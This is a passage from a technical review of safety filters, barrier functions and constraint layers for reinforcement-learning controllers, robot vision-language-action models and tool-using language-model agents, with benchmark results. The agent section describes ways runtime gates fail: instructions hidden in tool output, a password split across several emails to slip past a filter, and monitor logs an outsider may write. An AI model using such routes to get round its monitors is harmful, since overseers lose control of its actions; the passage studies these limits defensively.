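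Later results with projection have been better. Markgraf and colleagues trained good policies with it on four tasks, and Wu and colleagues' EIQP solver distinguishes infeasible problems from ones it hasn't finished solving. Grontas and colleagues used Πnet to imitate a small predictive controller, and the output met every constraint to within 0.001 in all 1,000 tests. But Grontas and colleagues generated their main benchmark problems so that a solution always existed, and their convergence proof assumes that a point exists strictly inside the limits. Neither condition is guaranteed for a machine at the edge of its safe set. A margin is still needed there, even with a better solver, and Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the boundary.

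Their advice is also based on two tasks with few state variables. They found that adding a penalty for each correction improved both projection and replacement enough to beat the average unprotected policy.

### A barrier as a filter, a reward or both

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used the same barrier function in a filter and in a reward, which makes the comparison much fairer. In their navigation task, an agent in a square world sets its velocity and has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The barrier $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter is the one-multiplier projection that Dalal and colleagues used, with $h$ written by hand.

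The barrier reward for a proposed velocity $\hat v$ is

$$r_{\text{barrier}}=\min\big(\nabla h^\top\hat v+\alpha h,\ 0\big)+\exp\left(-\frac{\|\hat v-v\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1,$$

where $v$ is the velocity after filtering. The first term is the amount by which the proposal misses the barrier condition. The rest falls from 0 toward −1 as the correction gets larger. Suppose the agent is 1 m from a wall, the barrier allows it to approach at 1 m/s, and it proposes 1.5 m/s. With $\sigma=0.5$, the two parts are −0.5 and about −0.63. The navigation task multiplies their sum by 100, so this single step costs the agent 113 points.

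Unlike an ordinary collision penalty, the barrier reward penalizes a fast approach while there is still time to slow down.

Yang and colleagues trained one policy with the filter, one with the barrier reward, one with both and one with neither, and tested them in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal.

| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
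|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Without a filter, adding the barrier reward raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points, from 51.4% to 91.9%. Running the filter too added at most about 7 more points. Most of the improvement in this task therefore came from information about the barrier, which the policy could learn during training.

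The policy with neither addition is a weak baseline. Its reward penalized a collision by only 1 point, but running out of time by 10. Better reward weights might have closed part of the gap without a barrier.

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained without one. The filter had always corrected its mistakes during training, and the reward did not discourage them. An engineer who plans to remove the filter after training therefore needs the barrier reward too.

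It is less clear whether the filter adds anything to the barrier reward. Without a filter at test time, the two policies trained with the reward differed by only 8 environments in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues also trained and tested policies with random disturbances to the velocity, scaled to 20% of the agent's top speed. Under these conditions, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward reached the goal in 91.7% of runs, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward alone. That difference is too large to be explained by the choice of test environments, but another training run might change it. During training, the filter also prevented violations and sped up learning.

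### A humanoid without its filter

Yang and colleagues then trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real robot without a filter. They left the filter out because a humanoid has little time and computing power for each control step, and because noisy estimates of its state make an explicit filter unreliable.

For obstacle avoidance, the barrier modeled the robot as a disc whose velocity the policy could set, and a depth camera located the obstacles. When the operators commanded the robot to walk into them, it changed its velocity to avoid a collision.

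For stairs, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, the vertical face of a step. The robot had no vision and relied on measurements of its own joints and motion. It climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm risers and concrete stairs outdoors. On 30 cm stairs, the robot went up and down with the policy trained with the barrier, but caught its feet on a riser and stumbled with the one trained without it.

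These demonstrations are impressive, but they don't give a failure rate. The paper also proves that $h$ can fall only slightly below zero if the time steps are short enough, but this bound applies only while the filter is running. Without the filter, no theorem covers the policy's next action, and in the navigation task the best policy failed in 73 of 1,000 environments.

### Networks with the same formulas

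Min and Azizan compared HardNet with networks trained on a squared penalty. In their vehicle experiment, both methods use the same barrier conditions and the exact vehicle dynamics. The vehicle has to drive around two elliptical obstacles while keeping a cost function low. Each network adds a correction to a conventional controller that ignores the obstacles.

Without any constraint, the network had a cost of 422, and its largest total violation along a trajectory averaged 158. Adding a penalty reduced the violation to 6.9 and raised the cost to 480. HardNet had no violations and a cost of 519, about 8% higher than with the penalty. A barrier QP placed after the conventional controller also had no violations, but its cost was 948 because it corrects each action separately and can't plan a lower-cost route.

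In the example trajectories, the penalty-trained network avoided both obstacles and violated only the barrier condition, which is stricter than avoiding collisions. This might be good enough for a delivery robot in an empty warehouse, and might take slightly less computation. But penalty training doesn't guarantee safety on other trajectories, and Min and Azizan's test doesn't measure how often the network would crash.

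In a second experiment, the networks learned to solve nonconvex optimization problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet met every constraint and ended about 1.3% above the optimal objective, while the penalty-trained network ended 8% above it. The penalty-trained network met the inequalities but missed all 50 equations, by 0.1 on average. Penalties are prone to this because a network's output will almost never satisfy an equation exactly. HardNet took 22 minutes to train, compared with 78 seconds for the penalty-trained network. On the test set it took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for the penalty-trained network and 1,182 for the conventional solver.

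The layer and the penalty differed most outside the range of the training data. Min and Azizan trained networks to fit a curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them between −2 and 2, with limits that applied over the whole range. The penalty-trained network had a mean squared error of 2.36 and a largest violation of 3.7, both slightly worse than without a penalty. HardNet's error was 0.16, with no violations. Both methods used the same formula for the limits, but the penalty applied it only at the training points, while HardNet's layer also applied it at test points such as $x=2$.

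Grontas and colleagues made a smaller comparison in the predictive-control example. They replaced the Πnet layer with a penalty and trained the same network twice, once with a heavy penalty and once with a light one. The heavy penalty enforced the constraints but led to worse solutions, and the light one didn't enforce them. Πnet's solutions were on average about 0.02% worse than the solver's.

Replacing a hard constraint with a penalty can leave a problem with no optimal solution. Suppose the loss is $-3u$ and the limit is $u\le1$, so the best permitted action is $u=1$. If the penalty $2\max(0,u-1)$ replaces the limit, each unit of $u$ above 1 lowers the original loss by 3 but adds only 2 in penalty, so training pushes $u$ upward forever. A penalty weight above the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is 3 here, prevents this.

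### Limits that only the penalty covers

In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no episode on six control tasks violated a limit that the filter enforced. But the filtered policies still broke limits on speed, angle and turning rate that had no barrier condition. Policies trained with penalties broke no limits, because the penalties covered all of them.

The filter did have an advantage during training when its conditions covered every limit. On a quadrotor tracking task, SAC with the filter produced 5.7 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 with a penalty and 24.5 with Lagrangian training. It also earned more reward than the penalty on all four quadrotor tasks. On a simulated walking robot, however, the policy with the filter broke the filter's one speed limit on 2.4% of steps, while the policy trained with a penalty never broke it.

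The quality of the filter's prediction also matters. With its predictive filter, the simulated car of Oh and colleagues had no violations and matched or exceeded the return of CPO, which received only a cost signal. When a network estimated the outcome of the backup plan in place of a simulation, the car had some violations, but still far fewer than with CPO.

The table shows results from the three studies with the clearest comparisons. Numbers are comparable only within a study. Those from Krasowski and colleagues are for TD3 on the quadrotor.

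| Study and method | Knowledge required | Violations | Task performance | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues: no protection | Task reward | 95% | Reward −0.90 | Network only |
| Random replacement | Dynamics, disturbance bounds, invariant set | None | Reward −0.19 | Safety check and sampling |
| Projection | Same as replacement | None | Reward −0.25 | Optimization problem |
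| Yang and colleagues: barrier reward only | Barrier, in training | At most 8.1% of runs | 91.9% reach goal | Network only |
| Barrier reward and filter | Barrier, in training and use | At most 1.0% of runs | 99.0% reach goal | Short formula |
| Min and Azizan: penalty | Barrier and dynamics, in training | Up to 6.9 per trajectory | Cost 480 | 0.2 ms |
| HardNet | Barrier and dynamics, in training and use | None | Cost 519 | 2.7 ms |
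| Barrier QP without learning | Barrier and dynamics, in use | None | Cost 948 | 579 ms |

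## Constraint layers on robots driven by vision-language models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs robot movements. It learns mostly by imitating recordings of people operating a robot remotely. The instruction can ask for almost anything, as with a general-purpose AI agent, but the output is about as simple as that of the controllers in earlier sections. It is typically seven numbers that set the gripper's velocity in three directions, its rotation about three axes, and whether it opens or closes. Engineers understand the mechanics that connect these numbers to the gripper's position, so a barrier condition can limit the numbers.

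The hard part is deciding what the barrier should protect. Engineers can't list the obstacles in advance because they depend on the instruction. For example, a milk carton is an obstacle when the robot is told to pick up a bowl on the same table, but not when it is told to pick up the milk, since it then has to touch the carton.

### From a picture to a quadratic program

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a constraint layer that can be added to a trained VLA model without retraining it. At the start of a task, a vision-language model receives the instruction and a picture of the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton". A detector draws a box around that object in the picture, and the software uses depth readings from two viewpoints to convert the pixels in the box into points in space. It drops the 20% of points farthest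 from the center, which are often stray readings, keeps the largest remaining cluster, and computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.

The barrier function measures the gap between the two ellipsoids along a direction $n$ of length 1:

$$h=n^\top(c_o-c_g)-r_g(n)-r_o(n).$$

Here $c_g$ and $c_o$ are the centers of the gripper and the obstacle, and $r_g(n)$ and $r_o(n)$ are how far each ellipsoid extends from its center along $n$. If $h$ is positive, a plane fits between the two ellipsoids, so they can't overlap. The controller rotates $n$ as the arm moves to keep the measured gap close to the true distance.

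A QP then finds the motion closest to the model's proposal that satisfies $\dot h\ge-10h$. Suppose the centers are 20 cm apart, the gripper extends 12 cm toward the obstacle and the obstacle extends 4 cm toward the gripper. The gap is then 4 cm, so the gripper may approach at up to 40 cm/s. The simulated arm receives 20 commands a second, so the gap can shrink by at most half in one step. The QP has a single constraint and takes 0.36 milliseconds to solve, less than 2% of the control cycle.

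Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has assessed the scene accurately and each ellipsoid fully encloses its object.

### How often the arm still hits something

To test the layer, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from an existing benchmark. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target and one with it in the arm's path. Each version has 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The base model was π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence.

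Adding the layer to π0.5 raised the share of episodes without collisions from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can hide the target. But on the longest tasks, which require placing two objects, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Collisions still happened in 31% of episodes, despite the proof. Hu and colleagues attribute these mainly to perception errors. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector put the box in the wrong place, or dropping stray points removed part of the obstacle. The layer also constrains only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things.

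### Moving hazards and the rest of the arm

The vision-language model is too slow to run at every control step, so AEGIS locates its obstacle only once. If the obstacle then moves, the constraint still applies to its old position. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slow model with a signal from inside π0.5. The network's *attention heads* compute how heavily to weight each part of the input, and in one head the weights concentrate on the object that the gripper is about to approach. The filter adds up these weights for each object over the last few steps, divides by the object's area in the image, and takes the object with the highest score as the target. All other objects count as obstacles, and a tracker updates their positions at every step. If no score is clearly the highest, the filter treats every object as an obstacle.

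The whole filter takes 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available, of which reading the head takes 0.8. When the obstacle moved during the task, the average collision rate was 27% with this filter, 71% with a filter that kept using the obstacle's starting position, and 76% with no filter. With stationary obstacles, the new filter had a higher collision rate than the fixed-position one (27% against 21%), but the fixed-position filter got the obstacle's outline from the simulator.

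This method does not apply its constraints to the object the policy is moving the robot toward. If the policy misinterprets the instruction and the robot reaches for a wine glass instead of the mug beside it, the constraints no longer protect the glass.

A robot's forearm can also knock over a glass while its gripper reaches safely for a dish. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) therefore covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each with its own constraint in the QP. The filter does not protect the elbow or upper arm. To follow a moving hazard, it tracks how small patches of the camera image shift and moves the hazard's ellipsoid accordingly.

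Across six patterns of hazard motion, including a stationary hazard, the average collision rate was 65.6% without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the new filter. These figures count any episode in which something pushed the hazard more than 1 mm. Counting only contact with the robot, the rate was 53.9% without a filter and 13.2% with the new one. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

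Agarwal and Raghunathan also measured how much perception errors contribute to collisions. With stationary hazards, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%. Replacing the camera-based estimate of the hazard with its exact shape and position lowered it further, to 14.4%. Better perception would therefore prevent a little under half of the remaining collisions. The others probably come from the unprotected parts of the arm and from the QP's approximate prediction of how each link moves.

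When the QP has no solution, Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, while Agarwal and Raghunathan's executes the policy's original action. Executing that action is a bad choice for a safety device, and their paper lists a safe fallback as future work.

### Correcting the plan while the model generates it

These filters correct one action at a time, but π0.5 generates ten future actions at once. It uses *flow matching*, which refines random numbers into a plan over several steps. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) adds a safety correction after each refinement step.

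The method adds up the planned velocities to predict the gripper's next ten positions. The clearance at each position must be at least a tenth of the clearance at the previous position. If the plan breaks this rule, an optimizer finds the smallest overall change to the ten actions that satisfies the rule, and the model continues refining from the corrected plan. The arm can therefore start turning before it gets close to the obstacle, and the model can adapt the rest of the plan to the detour.

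On SafeLIBERO, with the gripper's rotation left uncorrected, this method completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS. On the longest tasks, it completed 76.8% and AEGIS completed 43.8%. The method also avoided collisions slightly more often, in 82.8% of episodes compared with 77.9%. This comparison is unfair to AEGIS, which had to find the obstacles with cameras, while English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator.

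Even with exact positions, 17% of episodes had a collision. English and colleagues acknowledge that they model only the gripper and that their simplified shapes can underestimate the clearance needed. On one task, their method avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for physical and semantic safety, includes a simpler filter that corrects the whole sequence of actions after the model generates it. The filter has a slack variable, so its limit is soft.

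### Safe but lost

Hu and colleagues noticed that their layer sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, and that the model then behaved erratically. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a real arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, with 20 runs per condition. In one task, π0.5 had to put a sponge into a basket with an obstacle in the way. Without a filter, it collided in every run and succeeded in 30% of them. With a filter like AEGIS, it never collided but succeeded in only 5%.

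More varied training data made the models succeed more often with the filter. Each model learned from 200 demonstrations. When 150 of these followed curved or offset paths instead of the direct one, success with the filter rose to 65%, although none of the 150 contained an obstacle in the way. With demonstrations of detours around obstacles, it rose to 75%. The filter was still necessary, because without it these two models collided in 20% and 35% of runs, and in 50% and 65% when the obstacles were unfamiliar. Varied demonstrations thus had a similar effect to training with the filter, which an earlier section described, but the filter did not have to run during training.

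### Training the model to avoid damage

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language-action model with constrained reinforcement learning, which limits the expected total cost of violations, instead of adding a constraint layer. In the paper's benchmark, Safety-CHORES, a simulated mobile robot carries out long tasks in generated scenes with five kinds of hazard, including blind spots, dangerous equipment and collections of fragile objects. Compared with the best earlier method, this training reduced the total cost of violations by 83.58% and slightly improved task success.

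The reduction is large, but the remaining violations show that the constraint is soft. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticizes this kind of training for leaving violations or making the robot too cautious. Its method learns to estimate which states are still safe and trains the model to recover when it nears the boundary of those states. Across five benchmarks, its average safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's.

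*SafeDojo* (2026) compares AEGIS and SafeVLA on the same base model, which had already learned from collision-free demonstrations. It also introduces a third method, which trains the VLA model inside a network that predicts video of the results of the robot's actions. The table gives the results on SafeLIBERO with obstacles near the target.

| Method | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
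| Base model | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| AEGIS | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

AEGIS prevented the most collisions but completed the fewest tasks, and it did worse than the base model on the combined measure. The same layer had increased task success with π0.5. The results probably differ because the base model here already avoided many obstacles, so the layer had fewer collisions to prevent but still pushed the arm into unfamiliar positions.

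SafeVLA and SafeDojo had the advantage of training on scenes like those in the test. Neither had trained with obstacles in the arm's path, but both still completed about half of those tasks safely, compared with 30.5% for AEGIS. For a robot whose collisions do little damage, these results favor training. If a collision could injure someone, the trained policies' collision rates of 27% to 29% are far too high, and so is the layer's 18.5%.

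Results like these are the reason to report safety and success together. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark devoted to the gap between them.

### What each method can express

A constraint layer needs a formula for the constraint it enforces. Formulas exist for the distance between two ellipsoids, a speed limit, and a region that the gripper must not enter, but not for an instruction like "Handle the fragile object with care." An engineer could limit the gripping force, but a force that is right for a brick would crush an egg, and too little force would drop a full jar. A keep-out constraint doesn't help either, since the robot has to touch the object to handle it.

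Training requires only a way to judge what happened. In *SafeVLA*, code calculates the costs from the simulator's state, using the whole trajectory for fragile collections. The model may learn a careful way of reaching that nobody could have written down, but it may not apply it reliably to unfamiliar objects.

A vision-language model could close part of this gap by choosing the numbers in a formula. It might identify an egg and set the maximum gripping force to 2 newtons. The layer would enforce that limit exactly, even if the object was actually a jar that needed 10 newtons.

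### When the vision system misses a glass

Suppose a robot has to move a bowl on a table that also holds a milk carton and a wine glass. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to select the single most critical obstacle, and the model selects the carton. The QP then constrains only the distance to the carton, and the arm swings around the carton and breaks the glass. The constraint holds throughout, with $h$ positive at every step, and the solver meets its tolerance. The mathematics is as exact as it was for the cart and the wall, but the robot's safety now depends on a learned perception model.

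A safety margin protects a glass whose position the camera gets wrong by a few centimeters, but not one missing from the list of obstacles. Park and colleagues treat every detected object as an obstacle, which would protect the glass if the vision-language model wrongly left it off the list, but not if the detector missed it. Such a miss is plausible because depth cameras often fail on transparent objects.

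In one of Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the filter guarded the wrong object in 6 of 624 episodes, or about 1%. At that rate, a robot that carried out 1,000 tasks a day would guard the wrong object about ten times a day. The same wrong description caused all six errors, which involved the object that the system found hardest to identify. The error rate could be much higher in a kitchen full of hard-to-identify objects. Engineers can estimate that rate only by testing the perception system on the objects the robot will encounter, and these tests have the same statistical limits as test runs of a policy trained with penalties.

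## Why constraint layers do not extend to open-ended agents

A vision-language-action model moves a robot arm, while an open-ended agent writes text, runs code and calls software tools. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant with one tool that sends an email and another that transfers money. Suppose it can also run code. To project the assistant's actions onto a feasible set, a layer would need a distance between actions, a formula for the permitted ones, a model of each action's effects, and a state it can observe. All four are available for the robot arm, at least approximately, but for the assistant they are available for payments and little else.

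### The closest permitted message

Suppose the assistant proposes emailing a customer list to an outside accountant, and the list contains home addresses that must stay inside the company. It could send the list without the addresses, send only the totals, or ask the user first. Which of these is closest to the proposal depends on why the accountant wants the list. Counting changed words is a poor measure of closeness, since "Pay the invoice" and "Don't pay the invoice" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. A network can measure similarity of meaning, but that measure is learned too, and two messages on the same topic can have very different consequences.

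Language models do have one well-defined distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) proves that if some tokens are forbidden, action masking, which sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, gives the closest permitted set of probabilities by this measure. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the most likely one is forbidden, the other two get 0.75 and 0.25.

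Choosing the closest permitted token at each step doesn't produce the closest permitted message. Suppose a model starts 90% of its replies with "Sure" and 10% with "Sorry". Only 1% of its continuations after "Sure" are permitted, while all of those after "Sorry" are. Of the permitted replies the model would write without a filter, about 8% start with "Sure". A token-by-token filter allows "Sure" because at least one permitted continuation exists. As a result, 90% of the filtered replies start with "Sure" and then continue in a way the model would almost never have chosen.

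A layer can be safe without any distance measure, because it can block the action. Ray's proofs rely on this, since a blocked call has no outside effect and so can't break a rule that only forbids things. But doing nothing can cause harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at speed. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could also do damage.

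### Whether a written rule captures harm

Ray gives the assistant three rules. It must keep transfers to any one recipient under a daily cap, send nothing more once the user revokes access, and never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Software can check the cap with a counter, the revocation with a single stored bit, and the recipient by looking them up on the list. But deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgment. For example, "The man in the corner office is off sick again" identifies someone only to his colleagues.

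Whether an action is harmful also depends on facts outside its text. Deleting a folder is routine if there is a backup. In one of Ray's tests, 123 tool calls each appeared twice with identical wording, once where the user had asked for the action and once where the instruction came from text that a tool had returned. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. Given the context, a language model with 3 billion parameters rated the unauthorized version as riskier in 56% of pairs. One with 7 billion did so in 97% (ties counted as half), so better judges can use context but still make mistakes.

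A designer has to choose how many harmful requests to let through and how many harmless ones to block. Ray calibrated 23 judges on 97 harmless and 35 harmful requests. To keep the rate of missed violations at or below 10%, a gate using Gemma-2-9B as its judge had to block 78% of the harmless requests, and no other judge was significantly better overall. When the limit was 5%, every gate blocked all the requests.

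The small sample explains a lot of this. Only about half of the 35 harmful requests were available for calibration, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate, even for a perfect judge. More data would help, but misses would still accumulate over many violations. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of missing each violation, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 is 63%.

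### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A filter that searches each email for a password will miss one that is split across several emails. The layer that checked the cart only one step ahead had the same flaw. As with an energy budget, adding the history to the state helps. The gate can store everything the assistant has sent to a recipient and search the combined text. This search catches exact copies of the password, but not a description from which the recipient could work it out.

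A cruder rule can enforce the constraint exactly. If the password can leave only by email, the gate can block all outgoing email once the assistant has opened the file containing it. This works however the assistant words its messages, but it also prevents the assistant from answering a customer for the rest of the session, much as a low barrier gain keeps the cart safe by making it move very slowly.

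Engineers can write such rules in a general language instead of coding each one by hand. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a temporal logic that can express conditions on the order, timing and data of tool calls, and checks them with an existing program. The rules discriminate better when the log records how events relate to each other, but they then depend on log entries that an outsider may be able to write. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), runtime monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety improvements, but their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon.

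### Consequences and hidden state

The cart's barrier needed a model of how the cart brakes. A constraint layer for an agent that sends emails would need a model that predicts what the recipient does with each one. If the agent writes code, the layer would need to predict what the code does when it runs, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever reach a given command.

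The assistant also can't observe all of the relevant state. It can read an account balance, but it can't see whether the user approved a payment over the phone or who else has access to a shared folder. A robust barrier handles a sensor error of up to 0.5 m by adding a margin, but an agent's error about a colleague's intentions has no comparable unit.

The model also has to predict how the agent reacts to being blocked. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a blocked call, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation, so a designer cannot determine how well the gate will work from any number of ungated runs. In 949 test episodes, a strict gate reduced the rate at which the agent carried out unwanted instructions hidden in its data from 4.7% to 0.4%. It also blocked 78% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate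 comparison on 389 tasks, five unwanted outcomes occurred only when the gate was on.

### What formats and permissions guarantee

*Grammar-constrained decoding* is a constraint layer for text. Suppose a payment call must contain a name from the user's address book and a whole number from 1 to 100. At each step, a parser works out which tokens can still lead to a valid call, and the decoder sets the probability of all others to zero. After "10", the model can only add another "0" or end the number. Every finished call is valid, whatever the network's weights. A length limit may cut a call short, so the receiving program should reject incomplete calls.

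A constraint layer can ensure that an assistant's payment goes to someone in the user's address book and is at most 100, but not that the user owes that person anything or that the assistant won't make the same payment repeatedly.

Access permissions are enforced outside the model, by the server that holds the files or the money. The server checks whether the account making a call has the right to make it. If the agent's account can read a database but not write to it, every attempt to write fails, provided the server enforces its permissions correctly. This guarantee doesn't cover how the agent uses the rights it has. An agent that is allowed to read customer files and send email can leak the files, although each permission is reasonable by itself. An agent that is forbidden to delete a file can still destroy its contents if it is allowed to overwrite them.

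Someone has to write the rules for what an agent may do. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to translate written policies and tool descriptions into Cedar, a language for access rules. On a benchmark for medical agents, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules did. Software can prove that such rules have certain formal properties, but the people who wrote the policy have to judge whether the rules match what the hospital intended.

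### Barrier functions on generated text

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, treat a growing text as the state of a system and the next token as the action. Their barrier function comes from RoBERTa, a network that in this version scores text as positive, neutral or negative:

$$h(x)=s_{\text{positive}}(x)-\max\big(s_{\text{negative}}(x),\,s_{\text{neutral}}(x)\big).$$

The filter permits a token only if the current text $x$ and the new text $x'$ satisfy $h(x')\ge\gamma h(x)$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the current value is 0.5 and $\gamma=0.2$, the next value must be at least 0.1. A text that starts with a positive value therefore never drops below zero, for the same reason that the cart stays away from the wall.

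The language model Llama 3 continued the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" 100 times with each filter. The filter with $\gamma=0.2$ rejected an average of 138 tokens per text, while a plain blacklist, which is the same filter with $\gamma=0$, rejected 210. The stricter condition, $\gamma=0.2$, probably intervened less because it steered the text away from the boundary earlier.

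One of the blacklist's outputs includes the sentence "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." Few young researchers would find this text encouraging, but the classifier scored it as positive at every token, so it satisfied the constraint.

In a follow-up paper, Miyaoka and Inoue measured this gap by having a separate language model rate how positive the texts were, from 0 to 1. They picked 50 openings from Reddit that the unfiltered model tended to continue in a non-positive way. Unfiltered texts averaged 0.24. For $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.8, filtered texts averaged only 0.35 to 0.39, although the filter's own classifier accepted all of them. With $\gamma=1$, where each token had to leave the text at least as positive as before, the average rose to 0.66, but one text turned into a string of hashtags such as "#lovely" and "#fun". This setting rejected about 10,500 tokens per text,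 compared with 300 to 575 at the others, so it came much closer to the point where no token passes and the proof of minimal intervention no longer applies.

Another weakness of the classifier as a barrier is that it was trained on complete texts, but the filter applies it to fragments. For example, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" looks bad after the first three words. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tested a version that judges several tokens at a time.

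*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in a continuous-time model of a language model, controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a barrier function. According to the review *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a toxicity classifier therefore qualifies for almost every choice of the language model's weights. This solves the problem of finding a valid barrier, which is difficult in robotics. But a poor classifier presumably qualifies as easily as a good one, so the theorem gives no reason to trust the classifier.

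The projection can also act inside the network. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers it computes at each token. Distance between hidden states is easy to define, and the correction is a short formula like the one in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. It runs 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method. The barrier is again a trained classifier, and its training treats every hidden state in a harmful response as unsafe, including those for a harmless opening sentence. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property.

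### Filters trained on outcomes

Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes in the world, such as a collision or an overdrawn budget, and object to judging text at all. They use reinforcement learning to train a small language model as a safety filter. The model estimates whether failure is still avoidable and proposes a recovery action when the agent's action looks too risky.

In a driving simulation with text descriptions of the scene, the trained filter reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A filter with access to the exact state failed in 13.2%. General-purpose models prompted to do the same job succeeded in at most 39.5%. But the trained filter detected only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery would fail.

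In another experiment, the filter advised a driver played by a second language model. Its advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers had supplied the correct steering action in both cases, so the filter just had to put it into words. The remaining failures show how much harder control becomes when another person decides how to act on the advice.

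Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, apply a similar method to a robot that must lift an open bag of candy without spilling it. This task is hard to describe with equations, so they learn three things from camera images: a *world model* that predicts a compressed form of what the robot will see next, a classifier that recognizes a spill, and a value function that estimates whether a spill is still avoidable. They trained on 1,300 recorded attempts, some with spills. A policy trained on poor demonstrations spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those it lost a single piece.

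The filter still worked on a bag of a different color but failed on stiffer bags from another brand. Nakamura and colleagues write that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances", because errors in the three learned parts can combine.

A world model can make a wrong prediction without indicating any uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes one that, in an unfamiliar situation, predicted that the robot would jump from the edge of a failure region to a safe place. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each prediction with what the camera then shows and make the filter more cautious as the error grows. In their simulation, a car crossed a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. Earlier filters let it crash, while theirs intervened in time. They also prove a limit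 on how often the prediction error exceeds its estimated bound, but not on how often the car crashes.

In all of this work, a trained network determines the boundary of the safe set. Pandya and colleagues define failure exactly during training because the simulator reports collisions and prices, but they acknowledge that many agent tasks have no simulator that reports outcomes reliably. For the candy bag and for generated text, the definition of failure is also learned.

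### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would make the missing pieces explicit by giving AI systems three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. If a proof isn't possible, the verifier may instead give an upper bound on the probability of harm. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4% once they had better theory.

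Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to define formally in general. They suggest defining them for specific contexts, or using several specifications at once, possibly learned. A learned specification has the same problem as the trained classifier, though it could at least be inspected.

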